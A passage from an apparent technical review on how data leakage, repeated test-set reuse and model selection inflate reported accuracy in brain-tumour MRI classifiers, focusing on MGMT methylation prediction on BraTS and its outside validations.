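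*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) did find a drop in accuracy in a similar test. On a collection built from the same three sources, 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training. Six networks scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on the full test set, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 images with no duplicate in the training set and no patient known to appear in it. Asare removed shared patients as well as duplicates, which may explain the drop. Another possible reason is that Asare reports plain accuracy, which would fall if many of the removed images came from an easy class.

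Asare also tested the six networks on 1,675 images from another dataset, after removing any that duplicated the training data. Their accuracies had been within about one percentage point of each other on the original test set but ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on the new images, so the original scores could not be used to tell which networks would work on other data.

A better way to measure a leak is to leave the test images unchanged, remove from the training data any duplicates of them and any other slices from the same patients, and retrain the network. This keeps the difficulty of the test constant. The training set becomes smaller, so a fair comparison should also remove the same number of unrelated images from the original training set.

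### Four checks before trusting a score

The first check is to list the patient IDs in the training, validation and test sets, using the original archive IDs for BraTS cases. If any ID appears in more than one set, the split is wrong.

The list of patients should come from the files the code opens during training and scoring, not from the planned split. The UT Southwestern group's planned split had no shared patients, so checking it would not have revealed the leak. Printing the ID of each patient used in scoring would have shown that every one was also a training patient.

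The second check is to shuffle the molecular labels randomly among the patients and repeat the whole analysis, including feature selection, class balancing and tuning. The shuffled labels have no connection to the scans, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. With 163 methylated and 84 unmethylated tumours, about 95% of shuffles should give an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58, and the average of 20 shuffles should be within about 0.02 of 0.5.

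If a classifier trained on random labels has an average AUC clearly above 0.5, the test labels are reaching it. This check would probably have exposed the UT Southwestern error, because a network that memorises its training cases can memorise random labels too. It also detects feature selection done before the split. Accuracy is less suitable than AUC here, because its baseline for these patients is 66%, not 50%.

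A shuffled-label test can detect a slice-level leak only if all slices from one patient receive the same shuffled label. If the author shuffles slice by slice, recognising a patient no longer reveals the label. The test can also miss a patient who appears in the data under two names, because each name may receive a different label. It also misses a link between marker and hospital, since shuffling across the whole dataset breaks it.

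The third check tests for such a link with a header-only model, a simple classifier that the author trains on information that contains no anatomy, using the same split as for the main result. The BraTS MGMT files still differ in orientation, slice thickness and number of slices, so these can serve as inputs. The standardised images no longer have their original headers, so for these the author can use the name of the source collection from the archive's crosswalk.

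If this model has an AUC of 0.60 and the image classifier has 0.62, the image classifier may have learned little beyond where each scan was made. The comparison does not prove this, but the author then needs other evidence that the classifier learned more, such as its AUC within each hospital. A shortcut can also inflate a cross-validated score even if it is useless on a separate test set. On the chest X-rays, Vangala and colleagues' header-only model had a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set, but only 0.496 on the official test set.

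The last check, which takes the most work, is to make a new split by patient and retrain everything from the beginning, including any network that supplied masks or starting values. Ideally, a colleague who has not seen the original code writes the new scoring program, so that the same mistake is unlikely to recur. If the score falls by more than it normally varies between splits, something in the original split or code had inflated it.

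A corrected result should come from the same network and settings as the original, or the author will not know what caused the change. The 1p/19q correction may not have done this. Bangalore Yogananda and colleagues calculated the new results with nnU-Net, but the group's IDH and MGMT papers used a 3D-dense-UNet. If the original 1p/19q classifier also used a 3D-dense-UNet, the fall from 93% to 81% reflects both the correction of the error and the change of network.

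One new split is not enough to judge a small change in accuracy. Accuracy in the three groups of the 1p/19q correction was 78.7%, 79.8% and 84.4%, so it varied by almost six percentage points with no change to the method. An author can repeat the old and new procedures on several random splits and compare the averages. A fall from 97% to 67% would be obvious from the first split.

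## How repeated testing on the same patients inflates a score

A classifier can pass all four checks and still have an inflated score if its developers tested many classifiers on the same patients and reported the best. A single team may try hundreds of combinations of network, input images and settings, but it can report how many it tried or keep some patients for a final test. Many groups may also try different methods on the same patients in a public dataset over several years. Most of the failures go unpublished, so nobody knows the total number of attempts, even if every published paper is correct.

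### The best of many useless models

An AUC measured on a limited number of patients varies by chance. For a classifier that cannot predict the marker at all, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation from 0.5) is:

SE = √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative patients. With 61 methylated and 55 unmethylated tumours, the standard error is √(117 / 40,260), or about 0.054. About 95% of useless classifiers would score between 0.39 and 0.61 on these patients.

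If a team tests k independent useless classifiers, the best AUC should be about 0.5 + z × SE, where z is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of z is 1.87 for 20 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, which gives best AUCs of about 0.60, 0.635 and 0.675. The first few attempts raise the best score most, since the best of five would already score about 0.56.

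Testing on more patients reduces the inflation. If the two classes were the same size, the best of 1,000 classifiers that guess at random would score about 0.58 on 585 patients and 0.52 on 10,000.

Selection also inflates the score of a model that works. If 20 models all have a true AUC of 0.60, the best-scoring one will appear to have an AUC of about 0.70. Choosing it does no harm, since the others are no better, but the reported AUC is too high. *Overtuning* is a different problem. It occurs when a team picks a configuration that looks better but does worse on new data than one it had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overtuning in about 60% of tuning runs, although neural networks were among the more susceptible methods.

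A team can inflate a score further by using earlier scores to build the next model. Suppose 100 programs guess at random on the 116 patients. The best will get about 62% right. If the team keeps every program that got more than half right and combines their guesses by majority vote, the result will be right for about 70% of these patients but only half of new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares how the error in the score grows with and without this feedback. For k models chosen without looking at the n test cases, it grows roughly as √(log k / n). With feedback, it can grow much faster, as √(k / n).

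### Why similar models inflate the score less

These calculations assume that the models' chance errors are independent, but models that use the same images and similar networks tend to succeed and fail on the same patients. If the chance errors of every two models have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The next table gives the expected best AUC of useless models on the 116 patients.

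| Models tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.601 | 0.571 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.635 | 0.596 | 0.560 |
| 1,000 | 0.675 | 0.624 | 0.578 |

At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand models inflate the score only about as much as eight or nine independent ones.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

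Correlation between the models' scores does not remove the luck they share. If the test patients happen to be easy, every model will score well on them, so twenty similar models with an AUC of 0.60 do not provide twenty independent pieces of evidence.

### 1,380 configurations on 582 patients

Few papers on BraTS report how many models their authors tried. Oulia and colleagues trained 1,380 configurations of one network, VGG-16, to predict MGMT methylation. They varied the MRI sequences, the viewing plane, the number of slices, the method of combining sequences, and whether the network started from weights learned on everyday photographs. They set aside 116 of the 582 patients for testing and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other 466.

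The best configuration, which used 32 coronal slices from the T2 images, had an AUC of 0.642 in cross-validation and 0.553 on the held-out patients. The paper gives two test accuracies for this plane and sequence, 52.6% and 55.9%, so the AUCs are safer to rely on.

The validation AUC is an average over five groups of about 93 patients each. For a model with no predictive power, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.060 for one group and 0.027 for the average. The best of 1,380 independent configurations with no predictive power would therefore score about 0.59, so choosing among configurations cannot by itself explain a validation AUC of 0.642.

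Selecting the best configuration could still explain much of the 0.089 drop in AUC. If every configuration had a true AUC of 0.553 and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.64 in validation, almost exactly what the team found. But these configurations shared a network and often the same images, so their errors were probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, selection would account for about 0.063 of the drop, and with a correlation of 0.8, about 0.040.

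Some of the rest may be due to chance in which patients were in the test set. With 116 patients, the AUC of 0.553 has a margin of error of about 0.10, so the result is consistent with a true AUC of either 0.50 or 0.64.

Early stopping, which ends training when the network stops improving on some set of cases, is another possible cause. Oulia and colleagues used it but do not say which cases they monitored. If they monitored the validation group, they chose the stopping point using the same patients they used to calculate the validation score. Averaging over five groups would not remove this inflation, because it would be present in all five scores.

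The effect could be large. Suppose choosing when to stop amounts to picking the best of five independent useless networks in each group. The average validation AUC would then be 0.57 before anyone compared configurations, and the best of 1,380 independent configurations would score about 0.63. The real effect is probably smaller, because early stopping usually monitors the training loss rather than the AUC. But without knowing what it monitored, a reader cannot take 0.642 as evidence of a signal.

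Oulia and colleagues attribute the drop to the small dataset, which is partly right, because with fewer patients, chance has more influence on which configuration scores best. But a single configuration, chosen in advance and trained without the validation patients, should on average score about the same in validation and testing, however small the dataset.

They also suggest prioritising coronal T2 images in future data collection, because the best models often used them. However, chance tends to affect the scores of similar configurations in the same way, so a favourable set of validation patients could have raised the scores of all the coronal T2 models together.

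They also list a "best" network with pretrained weights for each of the three ways of combining sequences. These models had validation AUCs of 0.59, 0.55 and 0.59 and test AUCs of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.62. Models chosen by validation score should usually score lower on the test set, but all three scored higher. This would be expected if the models were chosen by their test scores, though the team does not report doing this. In that case, the 116 patients were no longer a held-out set for these models, and the selection could explain why pretraining appeared to improve generalisation.

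The team could separate these effects by publishing the validation and test AUCs of all 1,380 configurations. The average difference between the two would show the combined effect of early stopping and an easy or hard test set, because it doesn't depend on picking the best configuration. Any drop beyond that average for the winning configuration would come mainly from selection.

### Many teams and one public dataset

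Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, explain how the same problem arises between research groups. One researcher might test two relationships in a dataset and get p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no relationship exists.) The researcher halves the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.025 to account for running two tests, so only the first result counts as a finding. If two researchers each run one of the tests, neither corrects the threshold, and both report a finding from the same data.

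Thompson and colleagues' rule of thumb is that tests should be corrected together if one researcher running them all at once would have to correct for them. They accept that a study asking a really different question needs no correction for other people's tests. But they don't exempt a study merely because another person ran it or time has passed, since researchers could then avoid correction by sharing the tests among colleagues or waiting a month.

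Without correction, 20 independent tests of relationships that do not exist have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, and 100 tests have a chance of more than 99%. Thompson and colleagues compare three ways of tightening the threshold as studies accumulate:

- **α-debt** divides 0.05 by the number of tests so far. It leaves earlier results alone, so the total risk of a false positive still grows, but over 100 tests it cannot exceed about 26%.
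- **α-spending** starts with a budget of 0.05 and gives each test half of what remains. The total risk stays below 5%, but the threshold soon becomes almost impossible to meet.
- **α-investing** also spends from a budget but adds to it after each positive finding. It controls the expected share of false findings, and it needs a complete record of every test and its result.

They applied these procedures to the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of brain scans. They tested whether 182 behavioural measures were related to the thickness of 68 brain areas and treated each measure as a separate paper. The last column of the next table is based on a random order of papers.

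| Correction between papers | Threshold for papers 1, 2 and 10 | Papers with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 30 |
| α-debt | 0.05, 0.025, 0.005 | 2.5 on average |
| α-spending | 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00005 | 0.2 on average |
| α-investing | 0.025, then depends on earlier results | 0.4 on average |
| All 12,376 tests corrected together | – | 2 |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that most of the increase from 2 papers to about 30 reflects false positives, but their numbers do not fully support this. Each paper corrected for its own 68 tests, so if no relationship existed, only about 5% of the 182 papers, or nine, should have had a positive result. Related behavioural measures can produce false positives in clusters, which may explain some of the excess. Some of the 30 may also be real relationships that the strictest correction misses. Even nine papers with false positives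 from one dataset would be a serious problem.

The argument applies to MGMT classifiers because many groups have used the same 585 labelled patients to answer the same question. Under α-debt, the tenth group would need a p-value below 0.005. In practice, nobody can set this threshold correctly because failed attempts leave no public record. Counting only published papers would make the threshold too lenient, but it would still be better than no correction.

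### Evidence that large benchmarks survive reuse

The most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning have remained informative for years, which suggests that reuse does not always do serious harm. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) looked for overfitting from test-set reuse in 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle usually splits the test cases at random into a public part, whose scores participants see throughout the competition, and a private part that decides the final ranking. Overfitting to the leaderboard should therefore make public scores higher than private ones.

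They found little sign of it. The most popular of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores were nearly identical. Another had 24,263 submissions and a public test set of only 3,171 recordings, yet its top submissions tended to do slightly better on the private test set. In competitions where the leading submissions lost accuracy, they typically lost less than one percentage point.

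Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. One did not split its data randomly, three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 cases, and the fifth had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers, partly because small test sets make both scores noisy. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. For the 40 competitions scored by AUC, they could compare only overall scores and could not calculate how much variation to expect from chance.

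In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures to collect and label 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet one.

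Recht and colleagues concluded that these drops do not indicate adaptive overfitting to the old test sets. Later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they had more opportunity to adapt to the old images. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. Other researchers still often cite the drops as proof of overfitting, including Vangala and colleagues, who write that they indicate adaptive overfitting.

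Recht and colleagues' preferred explanation for the drop in accuracy on their new ImageNet test set is that its images were slightly harder. They built three versions of the set from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often human annotators had matched the images to their labels. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 or +2.1 percentage points, depending on the version. The choice of images alone could therefore produce or remove the drop.

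Recht and colleagues do not rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount. That would have left the ranking unchanged, and the lower scores on new images would have looked like the result of harder images. Such inflation matters little when choosing between two models, but it would mislead a hospital that needs to know how often a model is wrong. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated what happens when researchers tune every model in a comparison on the test set.

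These benchmarks probably lasted partly because the models were similar to one another. *The Ladder* (2015) proposes another likely reason, which is that researchers mostly check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best and ignore smaller differences. This protection may weaken when a leaderboard returns several scores at once, as the BraTS leaderboard does for different tumour regions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test cases needed for safe reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. This is the worst case, in which someone deliberately exploits the feedback.

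### Why small medical test sets may differ

ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images. If 1,000 independent models all had a true accuracy of about 76%, the best score among them would overstate that accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. With a test set of 116 patients, the best score would overstate it by about 13 points. New models were also much better than old ones at the tasks the large benchmarks measured. If MGMT classifiers differ little in true ability, their ranking on 116 patients will be mostly due to chance.

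In theory, a test set is harder to overfit through repeated use when there are many possible labels, so a test set for a yes-or-no marker is easier to overfit than ImageNet, which has many categories.

Medical competitions show larger problems than those in the Kaggle survey. For eight Kaggle challenges, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, compared the winner's lead over a program at the edge of the top 10% with the usual variation between public and private scores. In five challenges, the variation was larger than the lead. In a sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs, scores fell on the private test set by more than the winner's lead, which they interpreted as overfitting. The lead was larger than the variation in only the remaining two.

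*Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes an extreme case from a competition to predict whether head and neck tumours were related to a virus. The team that led the public ranking with a perfect AUC of 1.0 finished last on the private test set, with 0.52.

Participants can recover hidden labels from a leaderboard. A lung cancer competition had a public test set of 198 patients and showed scores to five digits. According to *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, one participant worked out every label from these scores and shared the method, which several others used to get perfect public scores. This is data leakage rather than ordinary selection. The final test used different patients, and two of the top ten models on that test had done worse than random guessing on the public set.

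Segmentation scores are less vulnerable to this inflation than molecular-prediction scores, because the tumour is visible and good programs already outline most of it. But the differences between leading programs are also small. The interval reported for RC-aware nnU-Net's gain roughly indicates how much the difference between two programs varies. If 20 equally good programs varied this much and a team chose the best on 219 validation cases, the chosen program's average Dice score would be inflated by about 0.012. Variants of a single network are more alike, but even if their differences varied half as much, the inflation would be about 0.006, more than the gains of 0.004 or less from several recent changes to nnU-Net.

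### The state of direct evidence on BraTS

No study appears to have directly measured how much repeated testing inflates scores by running the winning BraTS models from several years, unchanged, on new patients from the same hospitals.

Some papers nevertheless state that overfitting has occurred. *Robustness of Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Müller, Weickert and Graf, 2019) says that complicated models "heavily overfit the test set" and calls the benchmark saturated. Its experiments measured how well programs performed when the data was disturbed, for example by changes to the images. A program can be sensitive to such changes without any selection on the test set, so the experiments do not support the claim of overfitting.

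A 2017 entry shows how hard it is to interpret a drop in scores within the competition. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Radiomics Survival Prediction* (2018) reports lower scores on the hidden test set than on the training or validation cases. The team had seen no sign of overfitting before the final test. The median Dice score on the test set remained high, so the team suspected that some very difficult cases had pulled down the average. This is plausible, since selection would more likely lower many scores slightly than cause a few severe failures.

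Tests at other hospitals cannot isolate the effect of reuse either. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) added 24 new institutions to eight that had supplied BraTS test cases. The winning 2021 MGMT classifier had an AUC of 0.622 on the hidden test set and 0.562 on 400 patients from a hospital in Seoul. In both cases the hospitals changed as well as the patients, so any drop could come from the different population.

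The organisers are best placed to run the missing test, because teams have submitted complete programs since 2021. They would need new patients from the original hospitals, with tumours outlined under the same protocol, and would have to score old and new cases with the same version of Dice. If later programs lost more of their score on the new cases than earlier ones did, that would be evidence of benchmark overfitting, but if all programs lost the same amount, the new cases might just be harder. Drawing the old and new test cases at random from one pool would largely avoid this ambiguity.

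The test would need about 2,800 new cases, more than twice the public training set, to measure the gap between two programs to within 0.005. This assumes that the gap varies from patient to patient as much as it did between RC-aware nnU-Net and the ordinary version.

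## Predicting MGMT methylation: reported successes and outside tests

Researchers working on the same labelled BraTS patients have reported AUCs for MGMT methylation from below 0.6 to as high as 0.96. Because the scans and labels are the same, the difference must come from the methods or from how they were tested. Tests at other hospitals can help show which, and most have given results near the bottom of this range.

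Researchers hoped to predict methylation from scans before BraTS released labels for it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*, cite studies in which methylated glioblastomas tended to have nodular enhancement and compact swelling, while unmethylated ones had thick enhancement and swelling that spread into the surrounding brain. Other studies found no difference in any feature of a conventional scan. Seven earlier attempts at automatic prediction, each with at most 262 patients, had accuracies of 62% to 95%. The 95% came from the UT Southwestern group's 2021 study. In an erratum to a related paper, Nalawade and colleagues later reported an error in the group's cross-validation code.

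### The 2021 competition

The 2021 edition of BraTS included more patients than any of those studies. Its organisers released scans and MGMT labels for 585 patients and ran the competition on Kaggle, where 1,555 teams took part. The best AUC on the private leaderboard was 0.62. Robinet, Siegfried and colleagues (2023), in *MRI-Based Deep Learning Tools for MGMT Promoter Methylation Detection*, note that other teams scored close to this, slightly better than guessing. The winner ran a 3D ResNet on the contrast-enhanced T1 images alone, while the runner-up used all four sequences.

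Teams could follow their progress on a public leaderboard, which scored them on the validation patients. Qureshi, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Radiogenomic classification for MGMT promoter methylation status using multi-omics fused feature space*, count only 87 such patients. With so few, the AUC of a useless classifier has a standard error of about 0.06. If each of the 1,555 teams had submitted one useless classifier, and their errors had been independent, the best would have scored about 0.71 on the public board, well above the winner's final result. A team's public rank was therefore a poor guide to its private rank, and large moves between the two boards were likely even if nobody made a mistake.

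The private score is more trustworthy, but it is still the best of many final scores, so the winning program would probably score slightly below 0.62 on new patients from the same hospitals.

### The winning program in Seoul

Kim and colleagues ran the two leading programs on 400 glioma patients from Seoul National University Hospital. The winner had an AUC of 0.562 and an accuracy of 54.8%. The runner-up had an AUC of 0.512 and identified only 18% of the methylated tumours.

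Of the 400 tumours, 197 were methylated, which gives the AUC a margin of error of about 0.06. The winner's true AUC in Seoul was therefore probably between 0.51 and 0.62. This range just excludes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing, and it extends up to the winner's score in the competition, so the result doesn't establish that the program did worse in Seoul. An AUC of 0.7 or more in Seoul is very unlikely.

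The team also trained 420 models, combining four networks with seven choices of MRI sequences, three ways of dividing the BraTS and Seoul patients between training and testing, and five random starting points. The paper's text and tables disagree about which training data some of the results belong to, so the totals are safer to use than the separate figures. Test accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% for 337 of the models (80.2%), and AUC did not differ significantly from 0.5 for 252 (60.0%). A significant difference can also mean that a model did worse than chance. Only 167 models had an AUC above 0.5, while about half would be expected to if all of them were guessing.

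The Seoul cohort included 63 astrocytomas and 33 oligodendrogliomas as well as 304 glioblastomas, so 96 of its 400 tumours had an IDH mutation. IDH-mutant tumours are more often methylated than glioblastomas, and they often look different on a scan. Suppose 72 of the 96 were methylated, which would leave 125 methylated tumours among the glioblastomas. A program that recognised every IDH-mutant tumour and called only those methylated would have an AUC of 0.62, without detecting any sign of methylation itself. If it recognised only half of them, its AUC would be 0.56, the same as the winner's.

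Kim and colleagues could check this by calculating the winner's AUC on the 304 glioblastomas alone. They acknowledge that their models did not account for IDH status, because the BraTS data did not include it.

Poor labels are unlikely to explain why the programs could barely predict methylation from the Seoul scans, because the laboratory results were associated with how patients fared after treatment. Among patients with glioblastoma, the median time before the disease progressed was 514 days with methylation and 328 days without. At any given time, patients with methylated tumours had about half the risk of progression (hazard ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.72).

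### The same network on lung nodules

A low score might also mean that a network was faulty or unable to learn from 3D scans. Saeed and colleagues investigated this possibility after testing 35 combinations of network and MRI sequence on the standardised BraTS images. The average AUC in cross-validation ranged from 0.54 to 0.63. Larger networks did no better than small ones, and two transformers, a newer type of network, scored 0.55 and 0.57.

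They first examined which parts of the scan influenced the predictions of a small network, ResNet-10. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contributed most to a prediction, and also covered parts of the image to see how the prediction changed. In many cases the network relied mainly on the tumour, even when its prediction was wrong. It could locate the tumour but could not reliably distinguish methylated tumours from unmethylated ones.

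They then trained the same type of network to tell malignant lung nodules from benign ones, and it reached an average AUC of 0.856. Most of the predicted probabilities for the nodules were close to 0 or 1, whereas those for MGMT clustered between 0.4 and 0.6.

This comparison makes it unlikely that a basic fault in the network explains the result. It is weaker evidence that the network could detect a faint signal, because radiologists already judge malignancy from a nodule's appearance. A fairer control would be a molecular marker with a known but weak effect on the scan, tested on a similar number of patients.

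Saeed and colleagues also cite the training loss, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong answers, which settled at about 0.7. A network that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, so they conclude that their networks were in a random state. But a weak, well-calibrated classifier with an AUC of 0.60 would have a loss of about 0.68 if its scores followed a bell curve in each class. The loss therefore rules out a strong signal but not a weak one.

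The AUCs do not look random. All 35 averages were above 0.5, and their mean was 0.59. The 35 results are not independent, because the networks share patients, but even one classifier chosen in advance would rarely reach 0.59 by chance on 582 patients, where the standard error would be about 0.024. Something other than chance must have raised the scores. The networks could have detected a faint sign of methylation, or they could have recognised the hospital or the IDH status. If the team chose when to stop training by looking at the held-out patients, that would also have raised the scores.

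### Counting slices in the MGMT files

Qureshi and colleagues' image counts suggest that hospital differences may matter. The 307 patients with methylated tumours have 195,790 images in the MGMT files, about 638 each, while the 278 with unmethylated tumours have 152,852, about 550 each. Methylation cannot affect how many slices a scanner records, so the difference must come from chance or from hospitals that use different scanning protocols and also have different shares of methylated tumours.

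Anyone with the data can test this in a few minutes by ranking the patients by number of slices and calculating the AUC. If the AUC is clearly above 0.5, an image network might reach the same score by detecting slice thickness or the blur from resampling.

### Clear-cut tumours in Toulouse

Robinet and colleagues tested whether borderline labels explained the low scores. If they did, a classifier should do better on tumours far from the 10% cut-off than on those close to it.

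They trained a 3D ResNet-10 on 70% of the labelled BraTS patients. On the other 30%, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.65, depending on which sequences they used and how they combined them. For an outside test, they used 98 glioblastoma patients from two centres in Toulouse whose exact methylation percentages they knew. Forty tumours had no methylation, and the other 58 had between 8.4% and 85.4%, averaging 41%. The classifier did no better on the clear-cut tumours than on the rest.

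The comparison between clear-cut and borderline cases is weak because the numbers are small. The half of the cohort furthest from the cut-off included all 40 tumours without methylation and at most nine with it. The AUC for this half has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

The poor results on the full cohort are more informative. Few of the Toulouse tumours can have been close to the cut-off, since 40 had zero methylation and the rest averaged 41%. A classifier that had learned to recognise methylation in all but borderline cases should have done well on these tumours. Borderline labels in the BraTS data could still have made it harder for the network to learn during training.

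Robinet and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's more confident predictions were more accurate. They estimated confidence in four ways and recalculated the AUC on the BraTS validation patients after removing the least certain cases. With one method, the AUC rose from 0.63 for all patients to 0.70 for the most confident 30%. With the simplest method, it fell from 0.62 to 0.58. Each subgroup has only about 50 patients, and its AUC has a margin of error of around 0.16, so both changes could be due to chance. A doctor could not use these confidence scores to identify the patients whose predictions are reliable.

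### Much higher scores on the same data

Other papers report high accuracy. In *Integrating Deep Learning and Radiogenomics*, Abdelaziz, Dawood and Tantawy (2025) report 95% accuracy on the BraTS data. They also summarise a study by Koska and Koska (2025), which reached 88% accuracy on a subset of the same patients. The next table compares these results with lower ones, including that of Chen and colleagues.

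| Study | Cases scored | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 competition winner | Hidden test patients | AUC 0.62 |
| Saeed and colleagues | Patients in cross-validation | AUC 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Chen and colleagues | Patients in cross-validation | AUC 0.67 |
| Koska and Koska | Subset of the labelled patients | Accuracy 0.88, AUC 0.90 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Images in cross-validation | Accuracy 96.8% |
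| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 1,290 instances from held-out patients | Accuracy 95%, AUC 0.96 |

Publication date alone does not explain the high results, since Abdelaziz and colleagues also list a 2025 network with 63% accuracy on the BraTS data. Chen and colleagues give an AUC of 0.58 on these data for the UT Southwestern group's method.

Koska and Koska trained a 3D network on the area around the tumour, including tissue that looked healthy. Its accuracy was 0.88 with contrast-enhanced T1 and FLAIR but 0.81 with all four sequences. The four sequences include those two, so the network had no less information. The lower score may be due to chance or to the difficulty of training with more inputs. If they chose the two-sequence version by its score on the same patients, 0.88 is somewhat too high, but that alone would not explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.6.

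Qureshi and colleagues converted the scans into 348,642 separate images, almost 600 per patient, and shrank each to 64 × 64 pixels. They extracted features with a neural network and standard texture measures. Their best classifier gave each test image the label of the most similar training image.

The researchers attribute much of their success to an algorithm that discards uninformative images. It raised accuracy from 83% to 97%. The algorithm removed blank images, whose pixel values add up to zero, and these made up 27% of the data. In one set of results from before the removal, the classifier recognised 97% of methylated images but only 70% of unmethylated ones. It would have scored roughly the same by calling every blank image methylated and being right about 97% of the others. The algorithm therefore seems to have removed images that couldn't be classified, without making the classifier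 better at the rest.

The 97% on the remaining images comes from ten-fold cross-validation, which Qureshi and colleagues describe in terms of images. They do not say there whether all of a patient's images stayed in the same fold. If they did not, the training image most similar to a test image would usually be a neighbouring slice of the same tumour. The description doesn't establish that this happened. Repeating the experiment with each patient's images kept in one fold would settle the question, and so would reporting accuracy per patient.

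*Scientific Reports* published an *Author Correction* by Qureshi, Hussain and colleagues (2023) in the same year. A correction can concern a misspelt name or a main result, so its existence is not evidence against the 97% figure, but it is worth reading before citing that figure.

### A closer look at 95% accuracy

Abdelaziz and colleagues divided the 585 patients into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They state that all data from one patient stayed in one group, a safeguard that many other papers omit. A U-Net first outlined the tumour. They then stacked matching slices from three sequences into one colour-like image and passed it to two networks already trained on photographs. A final set of layers combined the outputs.

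Ten per cent of 585 patients is about 58, but the results table covers 1,290 instances. These are presumably slices, about 22 per patient. If so, the 95% is the share of slices classified correctly, and the paper does not give the share of patients classified correctly.

If the 1,290 slices were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 95% accuracy would be about 94% to 96%. But slices of one tumour look alike and have the same label, so a network tends to get most of them right or most of them wrong. If the network had correctly classified 55 of 58 patients, which is also 95%, the interval would be about 86% to 98%. The true precision lies between these two and is probably closer to the second.

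Methylated cases make up 52% of the patients but 66% of the 1,290 instances, so a model that always answered "methylated" would be right 66% of the time. The small test group may happen to have a higher share of methylated patients, or its methylated patients may have contributed more slices.

Even the wider interval is far above other teams' results. If the network's true accuracy were 62%, it would almost never get 55 of 58 patients right, so a lucky choice of test patients cannot explain the gap. Either the method is much better than the others, or the task or the test differs in a way the paper does not make clear.

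The paper describes the label in two ways. In one place, it says that the label file marks each case for the presence or absence of a tumour, and it defines a true positive as a correct tumour prediction. Elsewhere, it says that the label is MGMT status. All BraTS patients have a tumour, so the first description can't apply to patients, although it could apply to slices. Detecting tumour in a slice would be much easier than predicting MGMT status. The reported class sizes of 278 and 307 patients match the MGMT labels exactly, which suggests that the first description is a slip. The authors could confirm this by publishing the code that assigns a label to each slice.

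An accuracy of 95% is also higher than the roughly 91% that even a perfect classifier might score, given errors in the laboratory labels. But 91% lies inside the wider interval, so this is at most a reason for caution.

Abdelaziz and colleagues did not test the network on an outside cohort, so this study's result is unconfirmed, though nobody has shown an error in it. They could release the identifiers of the 58 test patients and one prediction for each. Another team could then repeat the split, and any hospital with scans and MGMT results could run the network. An accuracy of even 80% at a hospital like the one in Seoul would overturn most of the negative findings.

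### Outside results that favour a signal

Abdelaziz and colleagues list one study with a strong result at an outside hospital, by He and colleagues (2024), which reported an AUC of 0.86 on TCGA patients and 0.83 on patients from Beijing Tiantan Hospital. The title calls the model "computational pathology-based", so it apparently analysed microscope images of tumour tissue. If so, the result would show that methylation is related to how cells look, but it would not be evidence that an MRI scan reveals it.

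A better case comes from Doniselli, Pascuzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction*. They reviewed 26 studies, published up to the end of 2022, that predicted methylation from radiomic features. For 15 of these, they had enough information to combine the results:

| Studies | Pooled AUC | 95% interval | Variation between studies (I²) |
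|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 94% |
| Grade IV tumours only, with external validation | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.73 | 0% |

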